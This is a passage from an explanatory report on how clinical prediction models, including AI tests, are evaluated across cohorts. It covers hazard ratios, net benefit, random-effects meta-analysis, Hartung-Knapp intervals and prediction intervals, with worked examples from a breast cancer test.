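Cancer studies often report a hazard ratio as well. Researchers fit the same kind of equation, with the model's output as the score and a coefficient β in place of the slope. An increase of d in the score then multiplies the event rate by exp(β × d), so the hazard ratio depends on the size of d. Witowski and colleagues report a pooled hazard ratio of 3.63 for every 0.2 increase on their AI test's scale from 0 to 1. This is equivalent to 1.9 for every 0.1, or about 630 for the whole scale.

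Hazard ratios for different scores are hard to compare because they depend on the size of the step used. In 858 patients who also had Oncotype DX, a test of gene activity in the tumour, the hazard ratio was 3.67 for every 0.2 increase on the AI test and 2.09 for every 20-point increase on Oncotype DX, which has a scale of 100. Both steps are a fifth of the scale, but patients may not spread out equally along the two scales. If one test puts most patients in a narrow band, a fifth of its scale is a large difference between patients, and that alone will make its hazard ratio look large. A fairer comparison would use the hazard ratio per standard deviation of each score, measured in the same patients.

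A hazard ratio between a high-risk group and a low-risk group instead compares two groups whose make-up depends on the cutoff. Rahman and colleagues recommend Royston and Sauerbrei's D statistic, which fixes the cutoff by comparing the upper and lower halves of patients ranked by score. D is the logarithm of that hazard ratio and assumes that scores follow a bell curve. In a third of the German patients, D was 0.998, a hazard ratio of 2.71 between the halves. Under the same assumption, this is equivalent to a hazard ratio of 1.87 per standard deviation of the score. A reader who compared 2.71 from one paper with 1.87 from another could think the first model was much better when the two were equally good.

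### Would doctors do better with the model?

Neither discrimination nor calibration shows whether a model improves decisions. Net benefit does, for a stated threshold, which is the risk at which a doctor would act. A threshold of 10% means that the doctor accepts up to nine unnecessary treatments for each necessary one, so each unnecessary treatment counts as a ninth of the benefit of a necessary one. For a threshold t,

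net benefit = (true positives ÷ N) − (false positives ÷ N) × t ÷ (1 − t)

where true positives are patients above the threshold who have the event, false positives are those above it who don't, and N is the number of patients.

At a 10% risk threshold, ADNEX classified 578 of the 894 women as high risk, of whom 414 had cancer and 164 did not. The net benefit is 414/894 − 164/894 × 1/9, or 0.44. Giving everyone the advanced operation would treat all 434 cancers and 460 benign tumours, for a net benefit of 0.43. The model's advantage is small because nearly half the women had cancer. Compared with operating on everyone, using ADNEX would miss 20 cancers but spare 296 women with benign tumours the advanced operation. At this threshold, avoiding nine unnecessary operations counts as much as finding one cancer, so sparing those 296 women is equivalent to finding about 33 cancers. The overall gain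 is equivalent to finding 13 more cancers among the 894 women without any extra unnecessary operations.

Miscalibration can eliminate a model's benefit. In the invented cohort of 400, suppose doctors treat anyone whose predicted risk is at least 30%. With model A they treat only the highest-risk group, and the net benefit is 0.036. Model B has the same AUC, but with it they also treat the group whose true risk is 20%, and the net benefit is zero, the same as treating nobody. At a threshold of 35%, model B's net benefit is negative, so doctors would do better to ignore the model.

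Choosing the threshold is a medical judgement, and clinicians from different countries gave values from 5% to 40% for ADNEX. Researchers therefore usually plot net benefit over a range of thresholds, in a graph called a decision curve. In the German trial, Riley and colleagues found that the Rotterdam model had no advantage over treating everyone when the threshold was below 38%.

### The standard error of each measure

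To combine cohorts, researchers need a standard error with each result, because it determines how much the cohort counts in the average. They often get one for the C-index by bootstrapping. For ADNEX, this meant drawing 894 women at random from the cohort of 894, with some appearing more than once and others not at all, recalculating the C-index, and repeating this 1,000 times. The standard deviation of the 1,000 results is the standard error.

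If a paper gives only a 95% confidence interval, its width divided by 3.92 is roughly the standard error. In Providence, the largest of Witowski and colleagues' test cohorts, the C-index was 0.74 with an interval from 0.70 to 0.79, so the standard error was about 0.023. In Karmanos, the smallest, it was 0.066. For a hazard ratio, the calculation uses the logarithms of the interval's limits, and the standard errors of the log hazard ratio are 0.13 in Providence and 0.54 in Karmanos. The calibration slope is a regression coefficient, so software prints its standard error.

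Researchers can use the standard error formula given earlier for sample size to calculate the standard error of the logarithm of the O/E ratio, and to check published figures. For example, Riley and colleagues give an interval of 1.01 to 1.02 for the heart attack model. With 2,716 deaths among 38,642 patients, the formula gives a standard error of 0.0185 and an interval of about 0.97 to 1.05. The published interval looks much too narrow, and an understated standard error would give a cohort too much weight in a pooled result.

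Bootstrapping can also give a confidence interval for net benefit, but statisticians disagree about whether to report one. Those against it argue that a doctor has to choose some strategy, and that the one with the highest expected benefit is the best choice however uncertain the estimate. Anyone who wants to average net benefit over several hospitals still needs a standard error for each.

### Which measures to report

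In their part of the 2024 BMJ series, Riley and colleagues recommend reporting a calibration plot with a smooth curve, the O/E ratio, the calibration slope, a measure of discrimination and, if the model is to guide decisions, net benefit. They also recommend a measure of overall fit, such as the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the actual outcome. In *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), Van Calster and colleagues recommend four essentials for yes/no outcomes: the AUC, a smoothed calibration plot, net benefit with a decision curve, and a plot of the predicted risks for patients with and without the event. The BMJ list is more practical for a multi-country evaluation because the O/E ratio and the slope are single numbers that researchers can pool, while a curve is harder to average.

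Van Calster and colleagues also advise against 15 of the 32 measures they assess. Most of the 15 are "improper", meaning that a wrong model can be expected to score better than one with the correct probabilities. Classification accuracy, the share of patients on the correct side of the threshold, is improper at most thresholds that doctors would use. When they adjusted ADNEX's risks to fit the 894 women, the predicted risks became more accurate, but most summary measures of classification became clearly worse.

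Researchers disagree about how much weight the C-index deserves. Lillelund and colleagues argue that survival researchers rely on it far too much. They reviewed 92 papers from 2023 to 2025 and found that about 72% used measures that did not fit the paper's stated aim, or did not justify or correct for their assumptions about censoring. One paper set out to predict survival times in leukaemia but reported only Harrell's C-index. A model that predicted twice the true survival time for every patient would get the same C-index as a perfect model.

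There are also arguments for using the C-index. It doesn't depend on how common the event is, which helps when researchers compare methods across many diseases, and models that improve on it often improve on other measures too. A third argument, the weakest, is that any bias from censoring should affect two models on the same data equally. *Does a Developed Comorbidity Index Really Add Value?* (2026) explains that the bias in Harrell's version depends on how each score orders patients relative to their censoring times, so it generally doesn't cancel out.

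Van Calster and colleagues reject a different complaint about the AUC, that it is misleading when events are rare. They argue that the AUC measures discrimination and was never meant to reflect the consequences of wrong decisions. But they also say that no AUC value is high enough to show that a model is useful.

The two camps disagree less than it seems, since Lillelund and colleagues accept the C-index when the aim is to rank patients, for example for a scarce treatment. It becomes a problem when it is the main result for a model that doctors will use to judge one patient's risk. In the international Covid-19 evaluation described earlier, the model ranked patients fairly well on average, but its predicted number of deaths could be badly wrong at a new hospital. Reporting only the C-index would have left out this more serious problem. Witowski and colleagues used the C-index and the hazard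 ratio as their two main measures, both of which describe how well the score separates patients. Their test produces a score from 0 to 1 rather than a probability of recurrence by a given year. They show that recurrence over ten years rises with the score, but an O/E ratio for each hospital can't be calculated without a predicted probability.

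## How are the results from the cohorts combined?

Most evaluations combine cohorts in two stages. Researchers first calculate the C-index, O/E ratio or hazard ratio in each cohort, with its standard error. They then combine the results in a meta-analysis, a weighted average that gives more weight to more precise results. The weights usually come from a random-effects model.

### Why researchers don't merge the patients

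Merging all the patients into one group to calculate a single C-index creates pairs of patients from different hospitals. A model can score well on those pairs by using the shortcut described earlier, detecting the hospital rather than the disease.

Suppose cancer returns in 40 of 100 patients at hospital A and in 10 of 100 at hospital B. A model that takes the shortcut gives everyone at A a higher risk than anyone at B, but orders the patients within each hospital at random, so its C-index is 0.5 at both. Merging the hospitals gives 50 patients with a recurrence and 150 without, or 7,500 pairs. In 3,600 pairs, the patient with the recurrence is from A and the other is from B, and the model gets them all right. In 600, the patient with the recurrence is from B and the other is from A, and the model gets them all wrong. The other 3,300 pairs are within one hospital, and the model gets half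 of them right by chance. In total, it gets 5,250 of the 7,500 pairs right, so the merged C-index is 0.70, even though the model can't help a doctor at either hospital judge which of two patients is at higher risk.

For this reason, van Klaveren, Steyerberg and colleagues (2014, *Assessing discriminative ability of risk models in clustered data*) separate pairs of patients within a centre from pairs across centres. They argue that within-centre pairs matter most when the model supports decisions at that centre, such as whom to treat. Merging the cohorts can also make a good model look worse than it is. If B's scanner makes every tumour look more dangerous, the merged C-index can be lower than the C-index at either hospital.

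Merging the cohorts can also hide calibration errors. If the model predicts 100 recurrences in each of cohorts A and B, but 50 occur in A and 150 in B, the merged O/E ratio is 1.

Researchers who hold every patient's record can still analyse them all at once, as long as the analysis accounts for each patient's cohort (Abo-Zaid, Guo and colleagues, *Individual participant data meta-analyses should not ignore clustering*, 2013). Debray, de Jong and colleagues, in *Evidence synthesis in prognosis research* (2019), call this the one-stage approach and find it most useful when there are few studies, few patients in each, or follow-up times to model. For example, Witowski and colleagues fitted one hazard model to patients from three of their breast cancer cohorts, with a separate term for each cohort. The two-stage approach has a practical advantage across borders, because each hospital sends only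 a result and its standard error, so no patient's record has to leave the country.

### The model and its weights

The random-effects model splits each cohort's result into three parts:

result in cohort i = μ + uᵢ + εᵢ

Here μ is the average performance across cohorts. The deviation uᵢ is how far the AI model's true performance in cohort i is above or below that average because of the cohort's patients, scanners or treatments. The sampling error εᵢ arises because the cohort has a limited number of patients. The statistical model assumes that the deviations follow a bell curve with standard deviation τ, and that the sampling errors follow one with standard deviation SEᵢ, the cohort's standard error.

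Researchers see only the sum of the three parts. In the evaluation of the breast cancer recurrence test, the C-index was 0.62 in the Karmanos cohort from Detroit and averaged 0.71 over all five outside cohorts. The test may work less well for the Karmanos patients, or the 168 women in that cohort may have been an unlucky sample. One cohort's result isn't enough to tell which, but the spread of results across all the cohorts helps researchers estimate how large the true differences between cohorts tend to be.

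Each cohort's weight is

wᵢ = 1 ÷ (SEᵢ² + τ²)

The pooled average is the sum of each result times its weight, divided by the sum of the weights. Its standard error is 1 ÷ √(sum of the weights).

The table applies this to the five cohorts. The C-indices come from Witowski and colleagues' preprint and are the same in the version *Nature Communications* published in 2026. The standard errors and weights are new calculations from those rounded figures, so their last digits may be slightly off.

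| Cohort | Patients | C-index (95% interval) | Standard error | Weight if τ = 0 | Weight if τ = 0.012 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Providence | 1,733 | 0.74 (0.70–0.79) | 0.023 | 51% | 47% |
| TCGA | 911 | 0.70 (0.63–0.77) | 0.036 | 21% | 22% |
| UChicago | 421 | 0.67 (0.58–0.77) | 0.048 | 11% | 13% |
| Basel | 269 | 0.70 (0.60–0.80) | 0.051 | 10% | 11% |
| Karmanos | 168 | 0.62 (0.49–0.75) | 0.066 | 6% | 7% |

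The column for τ = 0 is the common-effect model, which assumes that the true C-index is the same everywhere and that the five results differ only by chance. Providence gets half the weight in this model because its estimate is the most precise. As τ grows, the weights become more equal, because even a large cohort shows how the test performs in only one new place. If τ were 0.10, Providence would get 23% of the weight and Karmanos 17%, and the average would fall from 0.71 to 0.69.

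The two models also differ in how much adding patients improves precision. Under the common-effect model, adding patients to the same five cohorts would shrink the standard error of the average toward zero. Under the random-effects model, the standard error can't fall below τ ÷ √k, where k is the number of cohorts. With τ at 0.05 and five cohorts, that limit is 0.022 even if each cohort had a million patients, and only adding cohorts would lower it.

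Many papers call the common-effect model "fixed effect", but the plural, "fixed effects", can mean a third model, in which each cohort has its own true value, unrelated to the others. Debray, de Jong and colleagues explain that the average then applies only to the studied populations combined. This average is a reasonable summary of five hospitals, but it gives no basis for estimating how a prognostic model would do at a sixth.

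For prognostic models, the random-effects model is the better default. Debray, Damen and colleagues point out in *A guide to systematic review and meta-analysis of prediction model performance* that validation studies usually differ in design and patients, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the variation in their results. They also consider weighting cohorts by their number of events, which largely determines a result's precision, but prefer weights based on the standard errors.

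### Estimating the spread between cohorts

Nobody knows τ in advance, so researchers estimate it from the results. The simplest method, published by DerSimonian and Laird, starts from a statistic called Q:

Q = Σ (resultᵢ − average)² ÷ SEᵢ²

Q uses the common-effect average, which is 0.712 for the five breast cancer cohorts. Each cohort adds a term to Q that measures how surprising its result would be if every cohort had the same true value. The Karmanos result is 0.092, or 1.39 standard errors, below the average, which adds 1.39² = 1.93 to Q. Providence adds 1.48, UChicago 0.75, TCGA 0.11 and Basel 0.06, so Q is 4.33.

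If only chance separated the cohorts, Q would average k − 1, which is 4 here. The excess, 0.33, is the evidence of true differences. Dividing it by a constant that depends on the common-effect weights (2,483 for these cohorts) turns it into an estimate of τ²:

τ² = (Q − (k − 1)) ÷ (Σw − Σw² ÷ Σw)

This gives τ² = 0.00013 and τ = 0.012. When Q is below k − 1, the formula gives a negative τ², so researchers set τ to zero.

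I², the share of the observed variation that chance does not explain, is the excess divided by Q, or 8%. It depends heavily on the size of the cohorts. With the same five C-indices but ten times as many patients in each cohort, Q would be 43 and I² would be 91%. The estimate of τ would also rise, but only to 0.04. This is a good reason to report τ, which is in units of the C-index, alongside I².

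Restricted maximum likelihood (REML) instead estimates τ as the value that makes the observed scatter most probable, with an allowance for having estimated the average from the same few results. Dividing by n − 1 instead of n makes the same allowance in an ordinary standard deviation. There is no simple formula for the REML estimate, so the software tries successive values until they settle. For the five cohorts, REML gives a τ of 0.020, while maximum likelihood without the allowance gives zero.

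| Estimate of τ | Pooled C-index (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| 0 (maximum likelihood) | 0.71 (0.68–0.74) |
| 0.012 (DerSimonian-Laird) | 0.71 (0.68–0.74) |
| 0.020 (REML) | 0.71 (0.67–0.74) |
| Published result | 0.71 (0.68–0.75) |

The choice of method hardly matters here, and the published figures match all three results to within rounding. The preprint lists the method as maximum likelihood, which can refer to either version.

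The choice between DerSimonian-Laird and REML matters more in other data. Debray, de Jong and colleagues pooled six studies of whether the progesterone receptor, a protein found in some tumours, predicts death from endometrial cancer. DerSimonian-Laird gave a hazard ratio of 0.62 with an interval of 0.42 to 0.93, so the protein appeared to be associated with better survival. REML gave a similar hazard ratio of 0.61, but its larger estimate of τ widened the interval to 0.38 to 1.00, which just reaches 1, the value for no effect. The guide by Debray, Damen and colleagues recommends REML.

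With few cohorts, any estimate of τ is very uncertain. Röver, Knapp and Friede (2015), in *Hartung-Knapp-Sidik-Jonkman approach and its modification*, analyse three studies of a genetic variant in childhood arthritis. All three methods they tried estimated τ as zero, but its 95% interval reached 0.33 on the log odds ratio scale, which would make I² 90%. The same interval method applied to the five breast cancer cohorts gives a range for τ from zero to about 0.12. Given these cohorts, the test could work equally well everywhere, or its true C-index could commonly differ by 0.1 or more between hospitals. This uncertainty has a modest effect on the average but a large one on any forecast for a new clinic.

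### Changing the scale before averaging

The random-effects model assumes that true performance follows a bell curve across cohorts. But a C-index can't exceed 1, so the values for a very good model cluster near 1, with a longer tail below. Confidence intervals calculated on the raw scale can also include impossible values. For example, a C-index of 0.95 with a standard error of 0.04 has a 95% interval that reaches 1.03.

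Ratios have a different problem, because their plain average depends on which number is divided by the other. Suppose a model's O/E ratio is 0.5 at one hospital, where it predicts twice as many events as occur, and 2 at another, where it predicts half as many. The plain average is 1.25, which suggests that the model predicts too few events. The E/O ratios are 2 and 0.5, so their average is also 1.25, which suggests that the model predicts too many. Averaging on a logarithmic scale and converting back gives 1 for both, because the two errors cancel.

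Snell, Ensor and colleagues (2017), in *Meta-analysis of prediction model performance across multiple studies*, used simulation to test which scales fit the bell-curve assumption. Their model predicted deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot usually in the leg, from the patient's age. For each setting they generated 1,000 validation studies that differed in how common clots were and how strongly age predicted them. Each study had 500,000 patients, so sampling error was tiny and almost all the spread between studies was true variation. The calibration slope usually followed a bell curve. The C-index and the E/O ratio were often skewed, most of all when the effect of age varied a lot between studies. Transforming them largely removed the skew.

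| Measure | Scale for pooling | Standard error on that scale |
|---|---|---|
| C-index | logit: log(C ÷ (1 − C)) | SE ÷ (C × (1 − C)) |
| O/E ratio | logarithm | √((1 − p) ÷ (N × p)) |
| Hazard ratio | logarithm | width of the log interval ÷ 3.92 |
| Calibration slope | unchanged | as the software reports it |

In the formula for the O/E ratio, N is the number of patients and p is the share who have the event. After averaging, researchers convert the result back to the original scale. Hazard ratios must also refer to the same increase in the score in every cohort, or their average is meaningless.

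The logit stretches the scale near its ends. An increase in the C-index from 0.60 to 0.65 is a step of 0.21 on the logit scale, while an increase from 0.90 to 0.95 is a step of 0.75. The transformation makes little difference in the middle of the range. Pooling the five breast cancer cohorts on the logit scale still gives an average of 0.71, with an interval of 0.67 to 0.74.

Snell and colleagues report that van Klaveren's team plotted its own data on both scales, found that the raw C-index fitted a bell curve better than the logit did, and advised others to make the same check. Snell and colleagues object that with few cohorts, a plot can't show whether a departure from the bell curve is real or due to chance, and that it mixes true variation with sampling error. Their argument seems right for most multi-country evaluations, which have too few cohorts for the check to be informative.

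Debray, Damen and colleagues applied the full method (rescaled measures, REML and the Hartung-Knapp interval described below) to the additive EuroSCORE, a points-based version of the heart surgery score mentioned earlier. They collected 22 validations covering more than 100,000 patients having coronary bypass surgery. For seven of these, they approximated the standard error of the C-index because the papers gave no measure of uncertainty. The pooled C-index for death within 30 days was 0.79 (interval 0.77 to 0.81). The pooled O/E ratio was 0.53, so on average about half as many patients died as the score predicted.

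Studies often report one measure but not another, and pooling the two measures together can recover some of the missing information. In the endometrial cancer example, six studies reported death from the cancer and eleven reported how long patients lived without the disease getting worse. When Debray, de Jong and colleagues pooled the two outcomes jointly, the hazard ratio for death from the cancer went from 0.61 to 0.48 and its interval no longer included 1. The method needs the correlation between the two estimates within each study, which papers rarely report.

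### When close agreement makes an interval too narrow

The ordinary 95% interval for a pooled average extends 1.96 standard errors either way and assumes that τ is known exactly. When there are few cohorts and real differences between them, the interval is too short and misses the true average more than 5% of the time.

Hartung and Knapp, and separately Sidik and Jonkman, proposed a replacement that many guides now recommend. It calculates a factor from the scatter of the results around the pooled average:

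q = Σ wᵢ × (resultᵢ − average)² ÷ (k − 1)

The interval is then the average plus or minus t × √q × SE. The value of t, from Student's t distribution, allows for the small number of cohorts. It is 4.30 for three cohorts and 2.78 for five, compared with 1.96 in the ordinary formula. If the results scatter about as much as their standard errors and τ imply, q is near 1 and the interval is wider than the ordinary one.

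The trouble comes when the results happen to agree closely. Three of the five breast cancer cohorts also had results from Oncotype DX, the test of gene activity. For these patients, the AI test's hazard ratios for every 0.2 increase in its score were:

| Cohort | Hazard ratio (95% interval) | Logarithm | Standard error of the logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karmanos | 3.82 (1.33–10.98) | 1.34 | 0.54 |
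| Basel | 3.98 (1.92–8.25) | 1.38 | 0.37 |
| UChicago | 3.26 (1.45–7.31) | 1.18 | 0.41 |

The three log hazard ratios are all within 0.2 of each other, although each is imprecise, with a standard error of about 0.4 or 0.5. Q is 0.14, far below its expected value of 2, so the estimate of τ is zero. The average log hazard ratio is 1.30, with a standard error of 0.246. This gives a hazard ratio of about 3.7, with an ordinary interval of 2.27 to 5.95.

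For the Hartung-Knapp interval, q is 0.068 and its square root is 0.26. Multiplying by 4.30 gives 1.12, so the interval extends 1.12 standard errors either way instead of 1.96. It runs from 2.79 to 4.84, which is the interval that Witowski and colleagues published. The method is meant to add caution, but here it makes the interval more than 40% narrower on the logarithmic scale.

The Hartung-Knapp method treats the close agreement between the three estimates as evidence of precision, but with standard errors this large, that agreement was mostly luck. Even if the true hazard ratio were identical in all three cohorts, estimates this close together would occur only about 7% of the time. More generally, with three cohorts and no true differences between them, the Hartung-Knapp interval is shorter than the ordinary one nearly 19% of the time.

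By contrast, the hazard ratios for Oncotype DX in the same cohorts were 1.36, 1.76 and 2.78 for every 20 points. They vary about as much as their standard errors imply, so the larger multiplier widened the interval as intended. The next table compares the two tests, using the same rounded figures. Its last column applies the correction that Röver and colleagues recommend, which keeps q at 1 or above.

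| Pooled hazard ratio | Ordinary interval | Hartung-Knapp (as published) | Hartung-Knapp with q at least 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI test, three cohorts: 3.67 | 2.27–5.95 | 2.79–4.84 | 1.28–10.6 |
| Oncotype DX, same cohorts: 2.09 | 1.39–3.16 | 0.85–5.15 | 0.85–5.17 |
| AI test, all five cohorts: 3.63 | 2.99–4.41 | 3.02–4.37 | 2.76–4.78 |

The published intervals suggest that the AI test's hazard ratio is known fairly precisely and that Oncotype DX might have no prognostic value in these patients. However, both tests are clearly related to recurrence under the ordinary formula, and both intervals are very wide under the corrected one. The published contrast is therefore due in good part to how scatter among three small cohorts affects the published formula. The problem nearly disappears with all five cohorts, where the published interval is only slightly narrower than the ordinary one.

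### Which correction to use

Setting q to 1 whenever it falls below 1 guarantees an interval wider than the ordinary one. Röver and colleagues tested this correction on simulated meta-analyses of 2 to 11 studies, with 10,000 simulations for each combination of settings. The uncorrected method worked very well when all the studies were the same size. When their sizes differed, its intervals missed the true average too often, especially with few studies. The correction brought this error rate near or below 5%, but with very few studies its intervals were too wide. It changed the interval in 61% of the simulations on average, so q is often below 1.

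Jackson, Law and colleagues (2017), in *The Hartung‐Knapp modification for random‐effects meta‐analysis*, compare six ways of handling the problem. One is never to use the method, another is to use it always, and another is the correction. The other three are hybrids:

- use Hartung-Knapp only when the estimate of τ is above zero;
- calculate the Hartung-Knapp and ordinary random-effects intervals and report the wider;
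- calculate the Hartung-Knapp and common-effect intervals and report the wider.

For the AI test in three cohorts, all three hybrid methods give an interval of 2.27 to 5.95. Jackson and colleagues conclude that Hartung-Knapp may be a suitable replacement for the ordinary random-effects analysis, provided researchers also run the ordinary analysis as a check. They worry that the correction makes intervals too wide and that each new adjustment will lead to another.

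Until recently, the main argument for the correction was that it was cautious. *A new justification of the Hartung‐Knapp method for random‐effects meta‐analysis* gives a better one. The Hartung-Knapp method resembles a regression in which the size of the errors is unknown and must be estimated from the scatter, so any positive q is reasonable. In a meta-analysis, however, the studies' standard errors and the estimate of τ already give some idea of that size. If these are roughly right, q should be near 1, and a value of 0.068 is more likely to reflect chance than errors that small.

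Other fields have had the same problem. *Anodal Motor-Cortex Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation and Explosive Lower-Limb Power*, a September 2026 review of whether mild electrical brain stimulation improves leg power, pooled three trials with effects of 0.61, 0.68 and 0.72. The pooled standard error was about a tenth of any single trial's, and the Hartung-Knapp interval was 0.53 to 0.81. The correction widened the interval to −0.23 to 1.57, and the review based its conclusions on the corrected interval. The correction made less difference in *White matter hyperintensity burden and post-stroke cognitive impairment*, from November 2026, which pooled four studies and found an odds ratio of 2.87. The interval was 2.19 to 3.76 by Hartung-Knapp, 2.10 to 3.92 by the ordinary formula and 1.73 to 4.75 after the correction.

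Neither interval for the three cohorts is wrong. The ordinary one, 2.27 to 5.95, is right if the test performs equally well in all three places, and the corrected one, 1.28 to 10.6, allows for a τ that can't be measured from three results. Reporting both would be honest. Both lower limits are above 1, so there is still evidence that the AI score is related to recurrence, but the estimate is less precise than 2.79 to 4.84 suggests.

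Researchers should also name the formula they used, since readers often can't tell from the result. The published C-index interval for the breast cancer test, 0.68 to 0.75, fits the ordinary formula, while Hartung-Knapp would have given about 0.66 to 0.76. The hazard ratio intervals in the same paper fit Hartung-Knapp, and the preprint's description of the random-effects model doesn't mention an interval method. *Methodological and statistical errors distort the effects of glucagon-like peptide-1 receptor agonist*, a January 2026 critique of a meta-analysis of diabetes drugs, describes a similar mixture. Of the seven pooled results it recalculated, three appeared to use the ordinary formula and four Hartung-Knapp, although the meta-analysis's methods section specified Hartung-Knapp.

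*Utilizing subgroup information in random-effects meta-analysis of few studies* (2025) describes a more elaborate method by Michael and colleagues that builds exact intervals by simulation, but it requires heavy computation and produces wide intervals. The paper adds that such methods do not solve the underlying problem, which is a poor estimate of τ. Röver and colleagues think Bayesian methods may be the way forward, since they let researchers use outside evidence about how large τ usually is. For prognostic models, that evidence could come from earlier models tested in dozens of hospitals.

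## How well will the model do in the next clinic?

A doctor whose hospital was not among those tested needs the prediction interval, the range in which the model's true performance in one new setting should fall. The pooled average describes performance across the tested hospitals, and even a very precise estimate of it may not show how well the model will perform at hers.

### Two intervals from the same data

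With k cohorts, the two intervals are:

confidence interval = average ± t(k−1) × SE

prediction interval = average ± t(k−2) × √(τ² + SE²)

SE is the standard error of the pooled average, and t is the same kind of multiplier as in the Hartung-Knapp interval. *Machine Learning for Live-Birth Prediction After IVF/ICSI From Structured Clinical Data* (2026), a review of fertility models, uses both formulas. Other researchers use 1.96 instead of t in one or both.

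The confidence interval reflects uncertainty about the average, and the prediction interval also includes how far the new clinic may be from that average. Adding cohorts shrinks SE towards zero but doesn't shrink τ, so the confidence interval can narrow almost to a point while the prediction interval still extends at least about 1.96 × τ either side of the average. *Clinical predictions using artificial intelligence in neurosurgery and its subspecialties* (2026) gives an average AUC of 0.86 for 241 studies that tested their models on outside or later patients, with a confidence interval of 0.85 to 0.86. Although this average is very precise, the results varied widely between studies, and I² stayed above 98%.

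For the AI breast cancer test in its five outside cohorts, SE is 0.0176 and τ, by the DerSimonian-Laird method, is 0.0115, so the square root in the second formula is 0.021. With five cohorts the multiplier is 3.18, so the prediction interval extends 0.067 either way, from 0.64 to 0.78. Witowski and colleagues published a confidence interval of 0.68 to 0.75. Most of the extra width comes from the multiplier, which is large because there are only five cohorts, and only a little comes from τ.

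The multiplier for the prediction interval is 12.7 with three cohorts, and the formula gives no interval with only two. In the three cohorts that also had Oncotype DX results, the AI test's hazard ratios were so similar that τ was estimated as zero, yet the prediction interval around the average hazard ratio of 3.67 runs from about 0.16 to 84. That range is useless to a doctor, but it fairly reflects how little can be predicted about a fourth cohort from three small ones.

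The formula also assumes that the new clinic comes from the same population of clinics as the cohorts. *Bayesian sample size calculations for external validation studies of risk prediction models* (2025) states this assumption explicitly. It plans a London test of a Covid-19 model and uses the spread of results across other regions of the United Kingdom to represent the uncertainty about London. This is reasonable if there is no reason in advance to expect the model to do better or worse in London than in the other regions. Four of the five breast cancer cohorts are American and the fifth is Swiss, so their prediction interval is more relevant to a hospital in Ohio than to one in India.

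### Why I² doesn't answer the question

Many papers report I² in place of a prediction interval, but I² depends on sampling error as well as on τ. If s is the typical standard error of a cohort's result, then roughly

I² = τ² ÷ (τ² + s²)

Suppose a model's true AUC varies between hospitals with a τ of 0.05. The value of I² then depends entirely on the size of the cohorts:

| Typical standard error of a cohort's AUC | I² |
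|---|---|
| 0.10 (very small cohorts) | 20% |
| 0.05 | 50% |
| 0.02 | 86% |
| 0.005 (very large cohorts) | 99% |

The model's performance at the next hospital is equally hard to predict in every row. In practice the top row can look even more reassuring, because with a few small cohorts the estimates of τ and I² are often both zero.

Delpino, Pimenta and colleagues (2025) pooled 88 studies in *Global performance of machine learning models to predict all-cause mortality* and found an average AUC of 0.831 (confidence interval 0.797 to 0.865), with an I² of 100%. The studies had between 148 and 1,264,000 participants, with a median of 8,367. Sampling error is very small in cohorts of that size, so I² would be close to 100% whether the true AUCs differed by 0.02 or by 0.2. Even the studies with fewer than 2,000 participants had an I² of 96%.

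The individual results are more informative, ranging from 0.512 for healthy people aged 70 or over to 0.99 for patients waiting for a kidney transplant. But the 88 studies used different models and different patients, and only 8% tested a model on another dataset. Delpino and colleagues conclude that performance depends heavily on context and that hospitals need local validation. The advice is sound, but their I² can't distinguish a drop in a model's performance in new settings from differences between the models themselves.

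Lee, Won and colleagues (2026) calculated prediction intervals for this reason in *AI-Based Sepsis Prediction in Hospitalized Adults*. Their 34 studies had an average AUC of 0.913 (0.887 to 0.933) and a prediction interval of 0.660 to 0.983. The interval is lopsided because they pooled on the logit scale. It is probably also too narrow, because nine of the studies used the same database, MIMIC-III, and the formula counts each study as a separate group of patients.

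A model's performance can be predictable even when its I² is high. Riley and colleagues, in their 2016 paper on big datasets, calculated the C-index in each of 364 general practices, an analysis the QRISK2 evaluations had left out. The table compares their result with those for the breast cancer test and from *Risk prediction models for prolonged postoperative opioid use*, a review that pooled 35 estimates from different models.

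| Evaluation | I² | Average (confidence interval) | Prediction interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI breast cancer test, 5 cohorts | 8% | 0.71 (0.68–0.75) | 0.64–0.78 |
| QRISK2, 364 practices | 81% | 0.83 (0.826–0.833) | 0.76–0.88 |
| Opioid-use models, 35 estimates | 99% | 0.79 (0.75–0.83) | 0.51–0.93 |

QRISK2 has ten times the I² of the breast cancer test but a slightly narrower prediction interval, so a reader who judged consistency by I² would wrongly favor the breast cancer test.

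### A score that started at 0.82

A single good result is even weaker evidence of how a model will do in the next clinic. *Empirical Evidence That There Is No Such Thing As A Validated Prediction Model* (Van Leeuwen, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of CRUSADE, a score for the risk of major bleeding in patients with one type of heart attack. A year after the score was published, a Spanish team tested it and found an AUC of 0.82, with a confidence interval of 0.77 to 0.87. A hospital could easily have taken that interval to mean that its own AUC would be at least 0.77.

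After eight more tests, the average of all nine is 0.69, with a confidence interval of 0.63 to 0.76, which doesn't overlap the interval from the first test. The estimate of τ is 0.09, and the standard error, calculated from the confidence interval, is about 0.033. The square root of 0.09² + 0.033² is 0.096, and multiplying by 1.96 gives 0.19. The prediction interval is therefore about 0.50 to 0.88, close to the published 0.50 to 0.89. In the next hospital, CRUSADE might predict no better than a coin toss, or it might predict very well. The stricter multiplier for nine cohorts, 2.36, would widen the interval to about 0.46 to 0.92.

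The nine tests corrected the average by 0.13 and showed how much results vary between cohorts, which no single test can show, however many patients it has.

EuroSCORE, the heart surgery score, has been tested far more often. Van Leeuwen and colleagues took 83 tests of its logistic version and recalculated the confidence and prediction intervals as they added one test at a time. Under the common-effect model, which sets τ to zero, the two intervals are identical, and their width is negligible after about 50 tests. Under the random-effects model, both intervals are unstable while there are few tests, because the estimate of τ is unstable. They then settle, and the confidence interval keeps shrinking while the prediction interval levels off at a width set by τ. More tests of EuroSCORE would improve the estimate of that width but would not reduce it.

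### What 469 heart models have in common

Most models have had few outside tests. Van Leeuwen and colleagues studied the 469 models in Wessler and colleagues' cardiovascular registry that had at least one outside test and complete information, 1,603 tests in all. Of these models, 239 (51%) had a single test and only 69 (15%) had five or more. A typical model therefore has far too few tests to estimate τ, the variation in performance between settings, and the standard methods tend to estimate it as zero.

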